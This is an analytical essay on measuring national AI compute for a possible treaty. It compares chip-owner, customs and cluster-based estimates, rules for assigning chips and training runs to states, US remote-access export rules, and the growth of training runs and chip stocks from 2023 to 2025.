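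This method gives no total for the United States. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together own 71% of the world's chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, but a significant minority are in an "Other" category that isn't broken down by country. The figures also count chips by owner rather than location, so chips in a Microsoft data centre abroad still count as Microsoft's. Whether a treaty should count them that way is a legal choice.

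The second method relies on customs records. Companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so a chip that ends up anywhere else has to cross a border, where customs officials record it. Analysts can estimate where the compute ended up by adding each country's imports and the chips China makes for itself. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, wrote that China's share would be about 18% if every chip counted equally. Measured in H100-equivalents, its share is 10% because it relies on slower chips. A treaty that counted chips instead of H100-equivalents would therefore nearly double China's figure.

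Customs records were not designed to count AI chips. World Trade Atlas, a trade-data site, points out that standard trade codes group them with ordinary processors and personal computers, and the records show value more reliably than model. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports is now on the table* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026. If all of that had been spent on Nvidia's Blackwell servers, it would have bought 4.0 million AI chips at $36,000 per chip, one bank's estimate for an early version, or 2.6 million at $55,000, the upper end of what Apple reportedly paid for a later version. Some of the money certainly went on machines without AI chips, so the true number could be lower still.

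A chip might also leave Taiwan, go into a server in a second country and then move to a data centre in a third, so an analyst who adds up imports without subtracting re-exports counts it twice. Two countries' records of the same trade don't always match either. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

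Smuggling probably explains much of the gap between the first two estimates, since the owners database leaves smuggled chips out of China's share. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Adding these would raise China's share from just over 5% to between 8% and 9%, close to the customs figure. The smuggling estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a larger figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, which is enough power for roughly a million H100s with their servers and cooling.

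The third method starts from data centres. Epoch AI also keeps a list of large clusters that researchers have found, estimates each one's computing power, and adds up the estimates by country. This method has the advantage that an inspector could visit the sites, but the list covers only 10 to 20% of the world's total cluster performance, according to *Epoch AI*, a news brief by Tech Jacks Solutions.

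Chinese clusters are particularly hard to find. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) used the same data and warned that the Chinese figures are lower bounds because they include only verified systems. China's true share isn't necessarily above 15%, though, because the list also misses most American clusters. The list understates a country's share only if it misses a larger fraction of that country's compute than of everyone else's. If the customs-based shares of 72% for the US and 10% for China also held in May 2025, the list covered Chinese compute about 1.4 times as completely as American compute.

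The customs method seems the best of the three for a treaty that assigns chips by location, because it aims to cover every chip and states already collect the records. The cluster list would be more useful as a check on customs records, since a large cluster in a country with few recorded imports would justify investigating.

The United States has five to seven times as much compute as China according to the two location-based methods. In the ownership data, the five largest American companies alone have about fourteen times as much as all Chinese companies combined. If duties were proportional to a state's share of the world's compute, China's would be three times as large under the highest estimate of its share as under the lowest.

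### Calculating a year's additions

Annual additions raise most of the same problems, with a deadline added, because the treaty body has to know which year each chip arrived in. For a single state the calculation is:

*net additions = production + imports − exports − retirements*

Gross additions leave out the last term. The result for the United States depends almost entirely on imports, while China's also depends on production, so the dispute over Huawei's output directly affects it. Taiwan's additions are hard to estimate because it handles an enormous number of chips and keeps few of them. If it packaged 10 million H100-equivalents in a year and exported 9.8 million, it would have added 200,000. But an error of just 2% in the export figure could put the calculated addition anywhere from almost zero to nearly 400,000.

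If a state sells 50,000 used chips abroad, the formula subtracts them as exports, so its gross additions fall even though it bought as many new chips as before. It would be more consistent to subtract only exports of new chips from gross additions and to treat exports of used chips like retirements, but customs records may not distinguish new chips from used ones.

The choice between gross and net additions also changes how states compare. Suppose state A buys 160 chips and retires none, while state B buys 15 and retires 5. B has 8.6% of the gross additions but 5.9% of the net additions. If a third state retires 10 more chips than it buys, its net additions are negative, the three states' total falls to 160, and A appears to account for 100% of it even though B also added chips. Shares of net additions stop making sense when a state's net additions are negative, so a treaty that allocates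 duties by share would do better to use gross additions.

Subtracting an earlier estimate of the stock from a later one gives annual additions only if both estimates use the same method. For example, subtracting the TPU total published before the January 2026 revision from the one published after it would have shown about a million new H100-equivalents, when the analysts had only revised their estimate of older chips. The treaty body would have to recalculate earlier years every time it improved its method, and perhaps revise states' duties for those years too.

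### When the stock and additions give different answers

With no retirements, the share of a stock that arrived in the past year depends only on how fast the stock grew:

*new share = 1 − (1 ÷ growth factor)*

If the stock of installed chips triples in a year, two thirds of it is new. The stock and the year's additions therefore consist largely of the same chips, so they often give similar national shares.

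If every state's stock grows at the same rate, each state's share of annual additions equals its share of installed chips, so the treaty could use either measure with the same result. Say A has 80 chips and B has 20, and both triple their stocks. A adds 160 and B adds 40, so B has 20% of the additions and still has 20% of the stock.

Suppose A still goes from 80 to 240 chips but B goes only from 20 to 30. B then has 30 of the 270 installed chips, or 11%, but bought only 10 of the 170 new ones, or 6%. A treaty based on additions would give B about half the share of duties it would get under one based on the stock.

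The three percentages in this example (20%, 11% and 6%) have an exact relationship. A state's share of the stock is a weighted average of its share a year earlier and its share of the additions:

*share of stock now = (old stock × old share + additions × share of additions) ÷ (old stock + additions)*

Here the old stock is 100 chips and the additions are 170, so B's new share of the stock is (100 × 20% + 170 × 5.9%) ÷ 270, or 11%. This is a weighted average of B's shares of the old stock and the additions, so it must lie between them. When a state changes course, the full change appears in the first year's additions but only partly in the stock.

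If B then reverses its policy and buys 160 chips the following year, as many as A, its share of additions jumps from 6% to 50%. Its share of the stock rises to 32%, and to 38% if both states buy the same number again the year after. Someone who looked only at the stock would see B catching up slowly and miss that it was already adding chips as fast as A in the first year.

The United States has acquired 72% of the compute added since 2022, but 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to 何. If it keeps acquiring 78% of new compute, its share of the stock will continue to rise towards 78%.

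Additions are also noisier, since they can change from year to year for reasons that have little to do with a state's plans. Buyers may wait for a better chip. Epoch AI has some evidence that growth in additions has slowed since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and could just be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia recently began shipping its next generation, Rubin, and had booked no revenue from it by July 2026. Another government can also interrupt the supply. When the United States blocked H20 exports in April 2025, China's additions of Nvidia chips fell regardless of how many its companies wanted to buy.

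Adding up several years of purchases, the usual way to reduce this noise, gives a total close to the installed stock when growth is this fast. At the recent worldwide growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, chips bought in the past three years make up 94% of all chips ever bought. Negotiators who wanted a treaty to use additions as an early warning would have to count them over a shorter period and accept more of the noise.

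## Which state a chip or training run is assigned to

A data centre can stand in one state, belong to a company from another and be used entirely by a customer from a third. Even with an accurate chip count, a treaty therefore needs a rule for assigning the chips to a state. For some states, the choice of rule affects the total more than all the counting errors combined.

### Four rules

- *Location*: chips count towards the state where they stand, and a training run counts towards the state where its chips stand.
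- *Owner*: chips, and any run done on them, count towards the state where their owner is based.
- *User*: they count towards the state of the company that decides what the chips compute, usually the one that rents them.
- *Developer*: a training run counts towards the state where the company making the model is based.

| Rule | Largest training run | Installed stock | Annual additions |
|---|---|---|---|
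| Location | Yes, if all the chips are in one state | Yes | Yes |
| Owner | Possible, but odd | Yes | Yes |
| User | Yes | Yes, at a given date | Poorly |
| Developer | Yes | No | No |

The developer rule doesn't work for counting chips because many chips have no model developer to assign them to, such as those that are idle or running a shop's recommendations. The user rule works badly for annual additions because a state's stock would rise whenever one of its companies took over a foreign company's lease, even though nobody had installed a new chip. The owner rule is odd for training runs because it would assign a run on rented chips to the state of the company that owns them, rather than the state of the company training the model.

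Suppose an American developer rents 200,000 H100-equivalents in a Gulf state from a local company and trains a model on all of them. At 35% utilisation for 90 days, the run takes about 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The location and owner rules assign both the run and the chips to the Gulf state. The user rule assigns both to the United States, and the developer rule assigns the run there too.

If the United States has 72% of 20 million H100-equivalents, another 200,000 would add only 1.4% to its total, but they would increase the Gulf state's stock fivefold if it has 50,000 others. Assigning the training run by location would affect both states' figures for largest run. If no other American run exceeded 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the US figure would fall by almost two thirds, putting the Gulf state ahead.

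Suppose a Chinese developer has a subsidiary in Malaysia that rents chips there from a Singaporean company. The location rule points to Malaysia, the owner rule to Singapore and the developer rule to China. The user rule points to Malaysia if the treaty defines the user as the company that signed the contract, and to China if it defines the user as the parent company.

Quartz (2026) reported on whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had acquired Nvidia's Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries without the licences that American law requires. The US government looks at the parent company in such cases. Its May 2026 guidance confirmed that a licence requirement dating from November 2023 covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered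 Entities* (2026).

A treaty that assigned chips to the home state of the lab using them, and ignored the lab's parent company, would credit the United Kingdom with more AI compute than all Chinese companies own, because Google DeepMind, which makes Google's Gemini models, has its head office in London. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that DeepMind was using about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Assigning chips to the parent company's home state would move all of DeepMind's compute to the United States.

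### Rented chips at home and abroad

Most leading developers rent at least some of their compute. By the same estimates, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Both own very little of this hardware and rent from companies including Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has also begun renting out compute. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

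A ranking of companies would put OpenAI near the bottom if it counted the chips each company owns, and at the top if it counted the chips each company uses. But Colossus 1 counts toward the American total under either rule, because its site, owner and user are all American. The rules give different national totals only when a rental or a building project crosses a border.

Epoch AI describes building data centres abroad as fairly common for the big American cloud companies. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common it is, using public reports on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. They recorded each project's operator, defined as whoever runs the site or provides the cloud service there. The operator is often, but not always, the owner. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but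 these made up 48% of the investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, American-operated projects made up 56% of the investment.

They combined this with another firm's estimate that 54% of the world's data centre capacity stands on American soil:

*54% + (46% × 48%) = 76%*

The United States therefore has 54% of capacity by location and about 76% if American-operated sites abroad also count as American. These figures cover data centres in general. For AI compute alone, the customs-based estimate in the previous section puts 72% in the United States by location, which leaves less room for American-operated sites abroad to raise its share.

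The 76% is a rough figure, because investment is only a proxy for computing power and Richardson and colleagues found no operator for 36% of the investment. If American companies run the same share of those projects as of the rest, about 75%, the total rises to nearly 89%. The true figure could also be lower than 76%, because China discloses little about its data centres, and these are less likely to have American operators.

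Switching from location to operator would lower the figures most for states that host foreign companies' data centres and have few of their own. Under this kind of treaty, a lower figure is an advantage. In 26 countries, all the investment that Richardson and colleagues could link to American or Chinese operators was American, and in eight it was all Chinese. Saudi Arabia was one of five with a mix. Figures would probably fall less for countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, which have large projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator.

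*AI Compute Sovereignty*, a census of public clouds by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, has a similar result. It covers nine cloud companies with about 70% of the global market and records where their AI data centres are, who owns them and who designed the chips. It found 132 cloud regions (groups of large, connected data centres) with AI chips, spread over 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. But if a country must also own the cloud company, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries remain.

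The census can't be used to set national figures because it counts regions, not chips. It found 26 AI regions in the United States and 22 in China, but the United States has about seven times as much AI compute by the customs-based estimate. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes the same limitation in its version of the method, which records whether a type of chip is available in a place but not how many there are. The census also leaves out private clusters like Colossus.

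The chip designer's nationality would make a poor fifth rule. Richardson and colleagues found that every AI project whose chips they could identify used American-designed ones. A treaty with this rule would assign nearly all chips outside China to the United States, including chips that no American company owns or uses. The designer's nationality does give the United States legal power over foreign data centres, though, which it used in November 2026.

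### An American rule about use

For years, American export law mainly regulated where chips went. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and repeated this in 2014. A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could therefore legally rent one in another country, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

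The next big proposal still assigned chips largely by location. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have given most countries a default quota of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the quota was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s per country. The US government never enforced the rule.

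Its replacement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to certain foreign companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or in a group of countries under American arms embargoes, which includes China. Commercial recommendation systems, like those of online shops and social media companies, don't need a licence.

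"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. At 35% utilisation, a cluster of that size would need over 14 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The limit applies to a single data centre or several that share work over a network, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also covers later changes of use, so a data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence before it provides that much computing power to Chinese customers. Data centres that were already providing it have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

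In the Malaysian example, the Chinese developer's rental would now need an American licence if it were above the limit, even though neither the data centre nor its owner is American. The rule therefore moves from location towards use, but it still takes location into account. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted from there. It exempts American companies from this second requirement if the suppliers file reports, so the recipient's nationality also matters.

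A treaty would have trouble using the rule as a model for counting chips, because the rule enforces a limit, which is easier than measuring a total. A hundred unconnected data centres could each rent 700 H100s to Chinese companies without needing a licence under this part of the rule. If licences were the only record, these 70,000 H100s would be missing from China's total.

Other governments may not accept this kind of reach either. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). A treaty could avoid this complaint, since its members would have agreed to the assignment rule.

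### The case for each rule

The argument for assigning chips and training runs by location is that the host state physically controls the hardware. It can send inspectors into the building or cut off the electricity, and international law recognises its authority over what happens on its territory. Location is also the easiest fact about a chip to check. But a host may know very little about what the chips are doing. In the Gulf example, the host could shut the cluster down, but it might never learn what the new model could do. Assigning the run by location would give the host heavy duties for a model it didn't design, while the United States, which could order the developer to test the model, would have no duties for that run.

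An owner rule relies on a state's authority over its companies, which international law recognises even when they act abroad. Richardson and colleagues point out, for example, that both the United States and China have laws that compel companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins (2023), in *Weaponized interdependence in a bipolar world*, argue that both governments have shown they can use their companies' positions in digital networks for security purposes.

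Owning a chip is a weak sign of responsibility for what it computes. A cloud company can refuse a customer or cut one off, but the customer decides what to train. Ownership can also be hard to determine. Outside investors jointly own some of xAI's data centres, and Epoch AI assigns chips to companies without strict legal criteria. That is fine for research, but a treaty would need a definition that can withstand a challenge from a state.

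The user rule comes closer to the idea of contribution than any other rule that can count chips. Whoever uses the compute decides what it is for and gets most of the benefit, so it seems fair that the user's state should bear the duties. But use is the hardest of these facts to observe. Cloud contracts are private, and one contract can change the user of 300,000 H100-equivalents without anyone moving a chip. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has directly disclosed its computing capacity over several years, measured in electrical power. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the compute Google DeepMind uses is 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's user estimates include only five American-owned companies, so they don't cover the compute that Chinese developers rent abroad.

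The developer rule is similarly appealing for training runs. The developer chooses how large a model to train, tests it and decides whether to release it, and its home state can regulate all of this. But the home state often can't check the developer's figure for the size of the run, because that would require access to chips that may be in a foreign data centre. The rule therefore depends on host states letting inspectors in, and a host state with no duties of its own has little reason to cooperate.

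It seems best to assign chips by location and training runs by developer. Each measure would then use the rule that fits it best, and in the Gulf example the host would have duties for the chips and the United States for the run. However, neither measure would count American companies' inference on chips abroad, even if they ran millions of copies of a model there.

### How double counting arises

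If states choose their own rules, the same chip can be counted twice or missed. In the Gulf example, the host could report the 200,000 H100-equivalents because they are on its territory, and the United States could report them because an American company uses them. If the host counted by user and the United States by location, neither would report them.

Richardson and colleagues' estimates indicate how large the overlap could be. If the United States claims the 76% of capacity that is on its soil or has an American operator, and every other state claims the capacity on its own territory (46% in total), the claims add up to 122% of the world's capacity. A state with a true share of 5% then appears to have 4.1%, and if duties depend on shares, its duties are lighter because two other states counted the same chips.

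A single rule for all states removes most but not all of this overlap. Under an owner rule, two partners in a joint venture might each report all its chips. A user rule is harder to apply, because it can be unclear who the user is. For example, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips and sells access to customers. OpenAI receives part of the revenue but doesn't control the chips, so Microsoft, OpenAI and the customers all have some claim to be the user. Epoch AI thinks counting this compute as OpenAI's would raise OpenAI's total by around 25%, or more than 400,000 H100-equivalents. Both companies are American, but the same arrangement between companies from different states would leave hundreds of thousands of chips in dispute.

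Training runs need a separate rule because a state's figure is its largest run, not the sum of its runs. Assigning one run to two states gives both a high figure, which negotiators might want if both have some control over the model. Splitting a run is more dangerous. Under a location rule, a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP shared equally between data centres in two states could appear as two runs of 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, both below the 10²⁶ threshold that the whole run exceeds. Each host should therefore report the size of the whole run.

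For chips, the treaty body could keep one register of clusters, with the location, owner and current user of each. It would use the same column to assign every chip to a state when calculating national totals, so no chip could count twice. The other columns would help inspectors, who need to know which company to ask about the work the chips are doing.

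## How the three measures diverged from 2023 to 2025

Nobody seems to have published all three measures for the same countries and years, so any comparison over time has to combine several sources. Here too, it would be best to assign chips to countries by location, but the yearly data list them by owner, so the national chip figures below do the same. Training runs are assigned to the developer's country, and Google DeepMind counts as American because its parent company is American.

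### Three years of figures

The largest runs come from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list and its later estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. It also estimates that this stock tripled during 2025 and that the year's additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. The stock was therefore about 6.7 million at the end of 2024, and buyers added 13.3 million in 2025 and 4.9 million in 2024, which leaves 1.7 million at the end of 2023. You et al. put Nvidia's AI compute revenue at $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023. That would have bought about 940,000 A100s at $12,000 each, or 300,000 H100-equivalents, so around 1.4 million of the 1.7 million were probably added in 2023.

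The five largest American owners' share of the world's AI chips is the best yearly proxy for the American stock. According to Epoch AI, that share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. The table uses 63% for the end of 2023 and 67% for the end of 2024.

The Chinese figures are the sum of Huawei's output and Nvidia's legal sales. Most of the sales figures come from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in which ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, tried to count every AI chip that Chinese companies can use.

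| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Largest run to date (FLOP)** | | | | |
| World and United States | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI |
| China | None known above 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ (list ends mid-2025) | Epoch AI |
| **Installed stock (million H100-equivalents)** | | | | |
| World | 1.7 (1.2–2.4) | 6.7 (6.3–7.1) | 20 | Epoch AI |
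| United States | 1.1 (0.8–1.5) | 4.5 (4.2–4.7) | 14 | Epoch AI |
| China | 0.22 | 0.55 (0.50–0.61) | 1.15 (1.0–1.3) | ChinaTalk, You and colleagues |
| **Year's gross additions (million H100-equivalents)** | | | | |
| World | 1.4 (0.9–2.1) | 4.9 (4.8–5.1) | 13.3 (12.9–13.8) | Epoch AI |
| United States | No figure | 3.4 | 9.7 | Epoch AI |
| China | 0.15 | 0.33 (0.28–0.39) | 0.60 (0.52–0.69) | ChinaTalk, You and colleagues |

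The world ranges understate the true uncertainty because they reflect only the possibility that "tripled" means anything from 2.8-fold to 3.2-fold growth. The American range for 2023 has the same basis, while the one for 2024 allows for any share between 63% and 71%. The Chinese ranges reflect only the uncertainty about Huawei. Errors in the underlying sales estimates would widen all of these ranges. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives a world total of 17.1 million and the same growth rate that Emberson found (3.3-fold a year), so it probably uses the same data and is a weak check.

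Some of the recorded growth in 2024 is an artefact, because the sales records include Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from that year. The true stock at the end of 2023 was therefore somewhat larger than 1.7 million. The figure for the American stock is also too low in every year because it leaves out companies such as xAI and CoreWeave.

From 2023 to 2025, the three world figures grew by similar factors. The largest training run grew tenfold, the stock of installed chips about twelvefold and annual chip additions between nine and tenfold. But all of the largest run's growth came in 2025, while the stock roughly quadrupled in 2024 and tripled in 2025.

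### The largest run stalls and then jumps

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained it on around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. The two figures are consistent if the chips achieved about 33% utilisation. In December 2023 Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which took an estimated 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

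No 2024 model with a compute estimate on Epoch AI's list exceeds that. The largest are GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, both at 3.8 × 10²⁵. If a treaty had counted only the latest year's runs, the worldwide maximum would have fallen by about a quarter in 2024. The list has no estimate for OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, so a larger run may be missing from this comparison.

In February 2025 xAI released Grok 3, the first model known to have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. It took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nine times as much as Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Grok 4 came five months later at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

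The largest training run stalled because developers prefer to train a model in one place, and until late 2024 no single site had enough chips for a much larger run. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centre had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, barely 1% of the world's stock at the end of that year. Colossus 1 in Memphis overtook it in September with 100,000, and had 200,000 by the following February. xAI released Grok 3 about five months after Colossus 1 became the largest. The largest run therefore came later than the chips that made it possible, because xAI had to install them, train the model and prepare it for release.

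Without xAI, the largest training run would have grown only threefold, to a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4. The world's largest run therefore kept pace with the world's AI chips over the two years only because one company chose to train an exceptionally large model.

### What Grok 4 took

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, where one H100-hour is one H100 running for an hour. Colossus 1, with 200,000 H100-equivalents, could supply that in 51 days.

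Epoch AI calculates the run's electricity use from its chip-hours. An H100 draws at most 700 watts. Other equipment in the servers and network roughly doubles this, cooling and power conversion add another 20%, and average draw in training is about three quarters of the peak. The total is 310 gigawatt-hours. At rental prices of around $2 per H100-hour, the run cost about $490 million, and a separate calculation from hardware depreciation and power prices gives the same figure. Epoch AI also estimates that the run used 750 million litres of water and emitted 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

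All of these numbers are uncertain because they depend on the chip-hours, which Epoch AI inferred largely from vague public statements by xAI. The chip-hours are also only loosely consistent with the estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At an H100's 16-bit speed, 246 million hours could yield at most 8.8 × 10²⁶ operations, so reaching the estimate takes 57% utilisation, which is near the top of the usual range. At 35% utilisation, the run would come to 3.1 × 10²⁶, less than the figure for Grok 3. The run could also have reached 5 × 10²⁶ at lower utilisation if part of the training used 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast.

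Grok 4's training run used very little of the world's AI computing capacity. Twenty million H100s running for a year supply 175 billion H100-hours, and the run used 0.14% of that. Even the 6.7 million H100s installed at the start of 2025 could have supplied 59 billion H100-hours in a year, of which the run would have used 0.4%. By the same calculation, GPT-4 took about 18 million H100-hours, or 0.12% of what the stock at the end of 2023 could supply in a year.

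### Why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Each earlier GPT generation had taken about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in which kind of training was most effective.

Until 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer match a model's performance with about a tenth of the original pre-training. In its example, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needs only $20 million of pre-training, with post-training unchanged.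 The savings vary by task, and the estimate uses limited data.

This explains how OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training at a new scale takes specially designed training tasks and many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023.

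OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer, estimated that it had around 500,000 GPUs of all kinds at the start of 2025. If GPT-5 had repeated the hundredfold increase in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4, its training run would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP and could have occupied about half of those GPUs for three months. Josh You said this "would be pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI needed them for customers and experiments. The chip identity gives a higher requirement. At 35% utilisation for 90 days, 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 370,000 H100s, almost all of the roughly 386,000 H100-equivalents OpenAI had at the end of 2024.

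Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute, which includes experiments as well as final training runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A measure based only on final runs would have shown a decline, because OpenAI's latest run was smaller than the one before it.

It is unclear how much compute was used to train GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's list gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than twice GPT-4o's figure, but this estimate is inferred from benchmark scores. Epoch's article on GPT-5 puts the cost of GPT-4.5 only slightly below Grok 4's $500 million. Even $200 million would have paid for 100 million H100-hours at $2 an hour, or about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 35% utilisation. The benchmark-based estimate is therefore probably too low, and GPT-4.5 may have been another run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

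Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that growth in training compute would resume and that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. It argued that post-training compute was growing too fast to remain a small part of the total, and that once it is a large part, tripling it nearly triples the total. OpenAI was also about to receive many more chips. Epoch AI acknowledged that a shortage of good training data or reinforcement learning tasks could still limit growth. In the Transformer article, Josh You didn't expect a new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

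The evidence from 2026 is thin. Epoch AI's summary of its findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in September 2026, but that summary may be out of date. It listed a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest AI data centre, while by November Epoch AI listed Colossus 2. Outsiders' guesses for the biggest models of 2026, based on estimates of how many chips each developer could spare, go up to about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If they are right, growth resumed and the largest run reached 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier than You expected. The largest run would then have grown about 2.6-fold since Grok 4, still slower than the long-run trend of roughly fivefold a year.

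### OpenAI's chips outgrow its runs

OpenAI is the best case for comparing chips and runs within one company, because Epoch AI could convert its disclosures of electrical power into H100-equivalents for all three years:

| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power (gigawatts) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Compute (H100-equivalents) | 103,000 | 386,000 | 1.7 million (1.3–2.2 million) |

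OpenAI's electrical power rose nine- to tenfold in two years. Its compute rose faster, about 17-fold, because newer chips do more work per watt. The world's stock of AI compute rose about twelvefold over the same period, so OpenAI's share grew. At the end of 2025, the company was using roughly 10% to 15% of the AI compute running worldwide.

OpenAI's largest known run grew much less. It grew threefold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 by the benchmark estimate, or about sixfold if GPT-4.5 took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and GPT-5's run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. At the end of 2023, OpenAI would have needed about 100 days to complete a run the size of Grok 4's using all its chips. Two years later it would have needed six days, assuming it could link chips at many sites.

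The extra chips went into work other than larger training runs. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and serving users, after giving research a larger share in 2024. A GPT-4-sized run needs about 8,000 H100-equivalents for three months, so with the chips it had at the end of 2025, OpenAI could have carried out around 200 such runs at once without raising the largest-run figure.

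### Where China's chips came from

China's stock grew about fivefold in the same two years, less than half as fast as the world's. Its sources also changed almost completely:

| Source (thousand H100-equivalents) | To end of 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 62 | – | – |
| Nvidia A800 and H800 | 155 | – | – |
| Nvidia H20 | – | 150 | 74 |
| Huawei Ascend | Not counted | 180 (130–240) | 530 (450–620) |
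| Total | 217 | 330 | 604 |

Each change follows an American export rule. Chinese companies could legally buy the A100 until October 2022. Nvidia then sold them the A800 and H800, which computed as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower links to other chips, until the United States banned those too in October 2023. Nvidia followed with the H20 in February 2024. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, estimates that Chinese customers bought almost 1.5 million H20s, or 224,000 H100-equivalents. Analysts estimate that about a million of those were sold in 2024, so roughly half a million were sold in early 2025.

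In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20, which stopped the trade. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), and official sales did not resume.

Huawei more than replaced the lost imports. It made mostly 910Bs in 2024 and switched in 2025 to the 910C, which is rated about two and a half times as fast. Its output in H100-equivalents therefore tripled, although it made less than twice as many chips. Huawei's share of China's counted additions rose from just over half in 2024 to nearly 90% in 2025.

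China's additions grew only 1.8-fold while the world's grew 2.7-fold. The halt in H20 sales explains part of the difference. If Nvidia had kept selling H20s all year at the pace of the first three and a half months, China would have added about 780,000 H100-equivalents, 2.4 times as many as in 2024. That pace may have been unusually high, since buyers who expected a ban had a reason to stock up.

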